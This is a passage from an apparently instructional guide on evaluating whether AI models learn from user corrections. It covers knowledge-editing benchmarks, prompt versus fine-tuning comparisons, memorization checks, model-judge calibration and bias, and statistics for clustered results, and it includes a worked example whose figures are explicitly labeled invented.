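Some corrections are about facts, and a fact has consequences. If the user says that Dana Reyes has replaced Tom Lind as the client's contact, the model should also address the next invoice to Reyes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six kinds of question:

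| What the question tests | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is Nicholas's sibling |
| Facts about the new answer | Nicholas's profession is now the profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Another route to the subject | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Another name for the subject | Nicholas is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
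| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods of editing weights, including MEND and MEMIT. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was 38% to 66%, depending on the model and method. Accuracy was at least 87% in every setting when the subject was called by another name. But on GPT-2, the three methods preserved other facts about the subject only 34% to 39% of the time.

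In samples of 200 failures, at least 68% were new wrong answers, unrelated text or replies such as "unknown," rather than repeats of the model's earlier answer. The edit had affected these responses without making them correct.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that," worked better. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it beat ROME, the third editing method, by 29 points on average. Newer editing methods haven't clearly solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, over 100 edits about well-known subjects, three methods were 19% to 26% accurate on logical consequences. All three scored zero on questions that referred to the subject indirectly.

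### Completing a sentence or answering a user

Part of the difficulty may come from how researchers test edited models. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the usual tests measure the wrong kind of generalization. Researchers give an edited model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the job held by Thomas Davis Lamb's father, and require the answer to come immediately. A chatbot user would instead ask a question, and the model could first recall who the father was and then work out his job.

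In theory, an edit has the same problem as a single corrected date, because many settings of the weights fit it but produce different answers to other questions. Which settings result depends on the biases of the editing method, including details that nobody chose with generalization in mind. For example, lowering MEMIT's learning rate reduced unwanted effects more than a set of constraints designed for that purpose.

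A model that can already combine facts has a way around this, because the edit only has to supply one fact and the model's existing skills do the rest. To test the idea, Ye and colleagues edited false facts into four models and then asked questions that needed a second fact as well, in an ordinary chat with no special instructions. A judge model scored how well the answers agreed with the edit, on a scale converted to 0–100. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

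| Method | Prefers the edited answer to a different question about the subject | Chat score on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6% | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 92% | 49.6 |
| MEND | 51% | 43.0 |
| ROME | 67% | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 75% | 60.8 |

The chat scores show that even old methods can produce edits that a model uses in its reasoning. With ROME, 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got none, so the model usually either fully used the new fact or ignored it. The middle column shows that the same edits also affected questions they shouldn't have.

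We can't tell how much the format itself helped, because results in the older format were based on how often the model preferred the edited answer, while results in the chat format were a judge's scores. The leaks were measured only in the older format and might be smaller in a chat. The explanation based on reasoning ability is also uncertain, because a model with only half a billion parameters still scored about 47 with MEMIT.

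In one case, fine-tuning also cut Mistral 7B's score for fluent writing from 98.6 to 21.4, though the model would have scored 100% on a test that checked only the edited fact.

The main test of a user's correction should look like ordinary use, with a normal request and time to reason if the product allows it. A model might fail to complete a sentence with "7 July 2026" but still write the date correctly when a user asks for a project plan.

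### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between putting information in the weights and putting it in the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented information or included that information in its prompt, then asked the same questions. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Without the fine-tuning or the documents in its prompt, the model did about as well as guessing on the three simpler datasets, so it couldn't have known the answers already.

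| Material | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities | Naming a person from a description, after seeing the name first | Almost perfect from the prompt, almost zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons of made-up things, each repeated ten times | Reversing the comparison | Better from the prompt, but by less |
| 69 pairs of statements about made-up things | Drawing the conclusion | Much better from the prompt, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
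| 2,200 documents about 110 disguised categories | Reversals, deductions and facts about barely mentioned categories | Better from the prompt overall, with little difference on the barely mentioned categories |

In the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model always gave a name it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. This is clearly memorization, because the model had learned which words to produce but couldn't use the link between them in reverse.

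Fine-tuning did beat guessing on reversals when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge, perhaps because the model could work out the answer from other facts. On some tests, a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than from the prompt. All the results come from one family of models, released in 2024.

A preliminary experiment taught the model a procedure, which is closer to a user's rule. The model had to transform formulas in a made-up way, for example by turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep." With few examples, it generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. With both methods, the model handled new combinations of familiar parts about as well as familiar combinations. So a model that can't reverse a fact it was trained on may still learn to apply a procedure.

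Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by giving a model the information in its prompt, having it rephrase that information and draw conclusions from it, and adding the results to the training data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the prompted one. C3PO, the method for training on verbal feedback, likewise generates its own examples.

A developer could do the same with the date correction by putting it in the model's prompt, having the model write 50 client documents, and training on them. But if the model wrongly applies the rule to memos too, it will spell out the month in those, and training will reinforce the rival rule. The evaluator should first test the prompted model on near-scope items and keep the generated documents separate from the held-out items.

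### Checking that the test detects memorization

A test that is supposed to reveal memorization should be tried on a model that is known to have memorized. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, provide a way to make such models. They train several copies of a model on the same data and change only how strongly the training rewards confident predictions:

training loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

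The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's predictions, which strengthens what it learns from text it sees repeatedly. When α = 0, training is normal and the model can still memorize, but raising α adds pressure to do so.

For each of five question sets, Zhang and Emami put 50 questions and their answers into the training data many times and kept 950 out. Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and question set. On OpenBookQA, a science question set, GPT-2 Small gained about 20 points on the seen questions as α went from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on the unseen ones went from 41.8% to 41.6%. Testing only the seen questions would have made the model appear to be getting better at science.

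Some of the paper's numbers may be unreliable. It gives GPT-2 Small's starting accuracy on unseen questions from one set as 45.8% in one table and 63.2% in another. It also treats a shrinking gap between the model's predictions on seen and unseen text as a sign of stronger memorization, although memorizing the seen text should widen that gap. Testing a measure on models known to have memorized their training text can expose this kind of problem.

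For the date test, the evaluator could train three copies of a small model. The percentages are made up to show the results a working test should produce.

| What the copy trains on | Corrected report | New client documents | Memos to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| The corrected sentence, hundreds of times | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Many client documents and memos with the right dates | 95% | 90% | 95% |

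If the second copy scored 70% on new client documents, the test items might be too similar to the corrected report, or the copy might have learned more than the evaluator intended. If the third copy scored only 30%, the test might be too hard or the scorer too strict. Either result is a reason to fix the test before using it on a real product.

The evaluator should test exact recall separately. In a fresh session without the report, the evaluator can give the model the first half of the corrected passage and see whether it supplies the rest. Zhang and Emami used a similar method, measuring how well models predicted the next 16 tokens after the first 32. Higher α made even passages that appeared only once in training easier to predict. Because some text is easy to guess, the evaluator should also try similar passages that were never in the training data. If the model continues "The kickoff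 meeting with" by giving the real client's name and date, that is a privacy problem even if the model has learned the date rule well.

### Memorized facts that became useful later

A model that has only memorized a correction may still be able to build on it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first trained models on invented facts in which a meaningless symbol stood for the relationship between two people. For example, "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" gave no hint that Ross was Finley's mother. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of these facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested them on the others.

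After the first stage, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. That rose to 76% after one pass through 50 facts per relation, with a single wording of the question. In another experiment, with facts about authors, training on one fact and one wording was enough for 75% accuracy on other wordings. The model could recall every author fact after six passes through the data, but continuing to 20 passes raised its later accuracy on new wordings from 89% to 98%.

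So memorization and generalization aren't opposites, and a failed transfer test shows only what a model can do at that moment. But the answers in this study were already in the weights, and the second stage mainly taught the model a new way to retrieve them. A date rule has the harder requirement of working for dates the model never memorized. Putting facts in the prompt also remained far better for reasoning. When a question required combining two facts, the model got at most 36% right after training, compared with 95% when both facts were in its prompt.

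Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with users' corrections, but it would be simple. One copy of the model trains on the March correction and then on a second date correction, in an email to another client. A control copy trains on an unrelated correction and then on the same second date correction, so both receive the same amount of training. Suppose the March correction alone leaves the score on new client documents at 20%. If the first copy then reaches 80% after the second correction and the control reaches only 50%, the March correction helped the model learn the rule, even though the first test found no transfer.

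## Scoring, sample size and a worked evaluation

After the model answers the test items, the evaluator has to grade the answers and estimate how much chance could have affected the score.

### Choosing a grader

A program can grade a date format by checking for "2 July 2026." It gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute to rerun. Programs can also check the length of a summary or the folder where a file is saved. If the user's correction was "be warmer when you turn people down," the grader has to be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that grades answers. Some tests need both kinds of grading. Beger and colleagues required an exact match for grids but graded the stated rules by hand.

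*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using model judges for answers that a program can't verify, as long as the evaluator checks them against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favor what is easy to score. Testing only date formats and word limits gives a precise result, but it covers only a small part of what users correct.

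### Checking a model judge against people

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, gives a good example of checking a judge. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then graded those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts or which version of the model had produced each answer. Weighted by each group's share of the 3,000 answers, the researcher's agreement was 91.4% with DeepSeek and 90.0% with Claude.

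The researcher sided with DeepSeek on about three in five of the disagreements, which implies that both judges were wrong on roughly 6% of the answers they agreed on. Because the judges agreed much more often than they disagreed, these shared errors make up most of DeepSeek's errors. An evaluator who labeled only the disagreements would have missed them, so grading answers from both groups was worth the effort.

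The agreement rate doesn't show how a judge distorts a score. For that, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, then:

true accuracy = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

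Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would distort a test of corrections like this:

| | No correction | After the correction | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 20% | 62% | 90% |
| Share the judge accepts | 42% | 67% | 84% |

The judge's errors raise the weak result and lower the strong one, so the measured gain from the correction shrinks from 42 points to 25. The normalized transfer score is 0.60 in both rows because the errors shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor. They cancel out only if the judge makes the same errors in every condition.

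Estimating the two rates requires human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with this judge, a 95% interval less than 10 points wide required about 200 labeled answers, even with unlimited test answers. With that many labels, the evaluator may not need the judge at all. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to help.

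*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how errors in human labels carry over into the judge's estimated rates. It therefore makes sense to have two people label the answers separately and settle their differences before comparing the agreed labels with the judge's verdicts.

A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a grader using only surface features of the answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They argue that a judge should ignore changes that don't matter and notice the ones that do. To test a judge for this on the correction about warmth, the evaluator could make two altered copies of a good rejection letter, the first with different paragraph breaks and the second without its kind opening sentence. Only the second copy should get a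 lower grade.

### Hiding the condition from the judge

The judge needs to see the rule, the task and the answer. Telling it which answers came after a correction may bias it toward scoring those answers higher.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models grade sets of story elements that models had picked from a shared list. On a seven-point scale, the same sets scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labeled them the judge's own selection than when it attributed them to another language model. The true source made almost no difference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false author labels shifted judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The labels affected choices of the best answer more than ratings of specific qualities such as coherence.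 Neither study used labels such as "corrected" and "uncorrected," but there is little reason to expect judges to ignore such labels.

Human graders have the same problem. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of medical research, found that trials exaggerated treatment benefits on subjective outcomes when assessors knew who had received which treatment. The exaggeration was negligible in an analysis that combined objective and subjective outcomes. So hiding the condition matters a lot when a person grades tone, but not at all when a program searches for a date.

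The evaluator can mix the answers from all conditions into one shuffled list and remove the file names. Some answers also reveal their condition in the text, for instance with "As you asked last time, I've spelled out the month." The evaluator should delete such remarks before grading.

### Counting rules instead of answers

More tests of the date rule can't show how well the model learns other rules. If the evaluator wants to know how well it learns from corrections in general, the sample size is the number of rules.

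A model that missed a rule will fail most of the cases that test it, so the answers for one rule tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians call such a group of answers a *cluster*. Ignoring clusters can make the *standard error*, which measures how much a score varies by chance, too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that the standard error on a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text was three times as large once the calculation allowed for clustering. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

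If every rule has the same number of cases, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

effective answers = answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per rule, and ρ is the *within-rule correlation*, which is 0 if the answers for a rule are unrelated and 1 if they are either all correct or all wrong. When ρ is 1, four answers for a rule give no more information than one.

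The calculation also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers all similar questions. A company that cares only about its own 50 house rules needs the benchmark accuracy, and testing those rules adds no sampling error. A claim that a model "learns from corrections" is about generalized accuracy and needs the wider margin.

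### Repeating the runs

A model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the runs and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise.

The benefit therefore levels off. Miller gives an example in which the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, it's usually better to spend the money on more rules. The evaluator should average the repeats for each case first, because five runs of 200 cases are not 1,000 independent answers.

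Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, as an easier solution. Lowering it changes the behavior being measured and can make the scores vary more between questions.

### Comparing two conditions

The evaluator should use the same cases in both conditions and compare the results case by case. Cases that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, so this comparison cancels out much of the variation. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers reduced this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

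*McNemar's test* is a paired test for results that are either right or wrong. It uses only the cases whose result changed. If the two conditions are equally good, a changed case is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the text-only version of APEX, Zhang and Lin compared a summary of the accepted result with the same summary plus the accepted attempt. Adding the attempt turned 14 failures into successes and two successes into failures. The probability that 16 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly is:

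p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) ÷ 2¹⁶ = 0.0042

The numbers in parentheses count the ways to get zero, one or two tails, and the 2 in front includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. The other 84 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't affect the test.

A small p-value is weaker evidence if the evaluator ran many tests. If an evaluator tests 20 differences and none of them exist, about one test will still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Holm's method* corrects for this by sorting the p-values and multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. Zhang and Lin's result was the smallest in a group of six related tests, so its adjusted value is 0.0042 × 6, or about 0.025. Among all 24 of their main tests, it was the seventh smallest, so its adjusted value is 0.0042 × 18, or about 0.075.

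Clustering weakens the result further. When Zhang and Lin treated related tasks as groups, the p-value was 0.047 before adjustment and 0.84 after adjusting for all 24 tests. An evaluator can avoid picking the most flattering figure by choosing the tests and groups before seeing any results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every pairwise comparison, not just the ones someone wants to report.

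Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Applied to rules, and with a target of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it simplifies to:

number of rules = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation (typical spread) across rules of the difference between the two conditions. If s is 40 points, detecting a difference of 16 points takes about 50 rules, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 500.

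### An invented evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to know whether its writing assistant learns from a single correction that it saves in its notes. The team collects 50 corrections from different users, about things like date formats, word limits and where to put sources. They choose only rules that a program can check, so the results won't cover tone. For each rule, they write one repeat of the corrected example, four new in-scope cases and four near-scope cases. The assistant answers each case once in each condition, to keep the arithmetic simple.

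| Cases | No correction | After the correction | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats answered correctly | Not tested | 96% (48 of 50) | Not tested |
| New cases answered correctly | 20% (40 of 200) | 62% (124 of 200) | 90% (180 of 200) |
| Near-scope cases with the rule wrongly applied | 6% (12 of 200) | 24% (48 of 200) | 8% (16 of 200) |

The repeats show that the assistant saved nearly all the corrections and could use them. On new cases, the normalized transfer score is (62 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 0.60.

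The correction also made the assistant apply rules where they didn't belong in another 18% of near-scope cases. When the rule was stated, the rate was 8%, so the assistant can usually respect a limit it knows about. Most of the extra errors probably occur because the assistant infers too wide a scope or saves too broad a note.

#### The margin of error

If the 200 answers on new cases were independent, the 95% margin on the 62% would be:

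1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) = 6.7 points

But there are four answers per rule, and their within-rule correlation is about 0.5. The 200 answers are therefore worth 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 80) = 10.6 points

The true figure is plausibly between 51% and 73%, so even if the 20% and the 90% were exact, the normalized transfer score could be from 0.45 to 0.75.

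The team can calculate a better interval for the normalized score by *bootstrapping*. A program draws 50 rules at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps each rule's results from all three conditions together. It calculates the score for that sample, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores.

#### Two groups behind one average

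An average of 62% could mean that the assistant gets about 62% of cases right for every rule, or that it has learned some rules and not others. Counting how many of the four new cases it got right for each rule helps distinguish the two.

| New cases right, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the evaluation | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Rules expected if every rule were at 62% | 1 | 7 | 17 | 18 | 7 |

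The assistant got all four cases right for 20 rules and none right for eight. Both counts are far higher than we would expect if it had a 62% chance of getting every case right. They almost exactly match what we would expect if the assistant had learned 30 rules as well as if someone had stated them (90% right) and learned nothing about the other 20 (20% right, as before the correction). This mixture gives an average of (30 × 90 + 20 × 20) ÷ 50 = 62% and also produces a within-rule correlation of 0.5.

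So the score of 0.60 means that the assistant fully learned about 60% of the rules, not that it learned each rule 60% of the way. The team can read the notes for the rules with low scores to see what went wrong. Four cases are too few to classify every rule, though, because a rule with two correct answers could belong to either group. The team would need more cases to classify those rules.

The same split changes the meaning of the near-scope result. The assistant can't overgeneralize a rule it never learned, so the 20 unlearned rules should still have an error rate of about 6%, or five errors in 80 cases. That leaves 43 errors in the 120 cases for learned rules, or 36%. If the team fixed the notes for the unlearned rules and changed nothing else, the overall scope-error rate would probably rise from 24% toward 36%.

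#### Is the new version better?

The team then rewrites the instructions for saving notes, and the score on new cases rises from 62% to 70%. Of the 200 cases, 34 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but this is unreliable evidence of an improvement because the test assumes that the cases are independent, and the four cases about each rule are related.

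To test the rules instead, the team counts a rule as passed if the assistant gets at least three of its four new cases right. The old version passed 29 rules. The new version passed nine that the old one failed and failed four that the old one passed, which gives a p-value of 0.27. A paired test on each rule's score out of four would keep more information than a pass mark does. Still, an eight-point gain is well below the 16 points that a test with 50 rules can reliably detect, so the team needs more rules before it can say the new instructions are better.

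### A template for the results

The report should list the results for repeats, new cases, near-scope cases and controls separately. The right-hand column shows results from the invented evaluation of the first version.

| Heading | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Product and version, where it keeps the correction, number of rules, cases and runs | Writing assistant, saved notes, 50 rules, nine cases per rule, one run |
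| Grading | Kind of grader and, for a model judge, its sensitivity, its specificity and whether it knew the condition | Program for all rules, so no results about tone |
| Repeat | Share of corrected examples now right | 96% (48 of 50) |
| Transfer | Share of new in-scope cases right, with a margin that allows for clustering, and the spread across rules | 62% ± 10.6 points, with all four cases right for 20 rules and none right for eight |
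| Scope | Share of near-scope cases with the rule wrongly applied, before and after the correction | 6% before, 24% after |
| Controls | Scores on new cases with no correction and with the rule stated, then normalized transfer | 20% and 90%, normalized transfer 0.60 |
| Comparisons | Every test the team planned, with adjusted p-values | None planned for this version |
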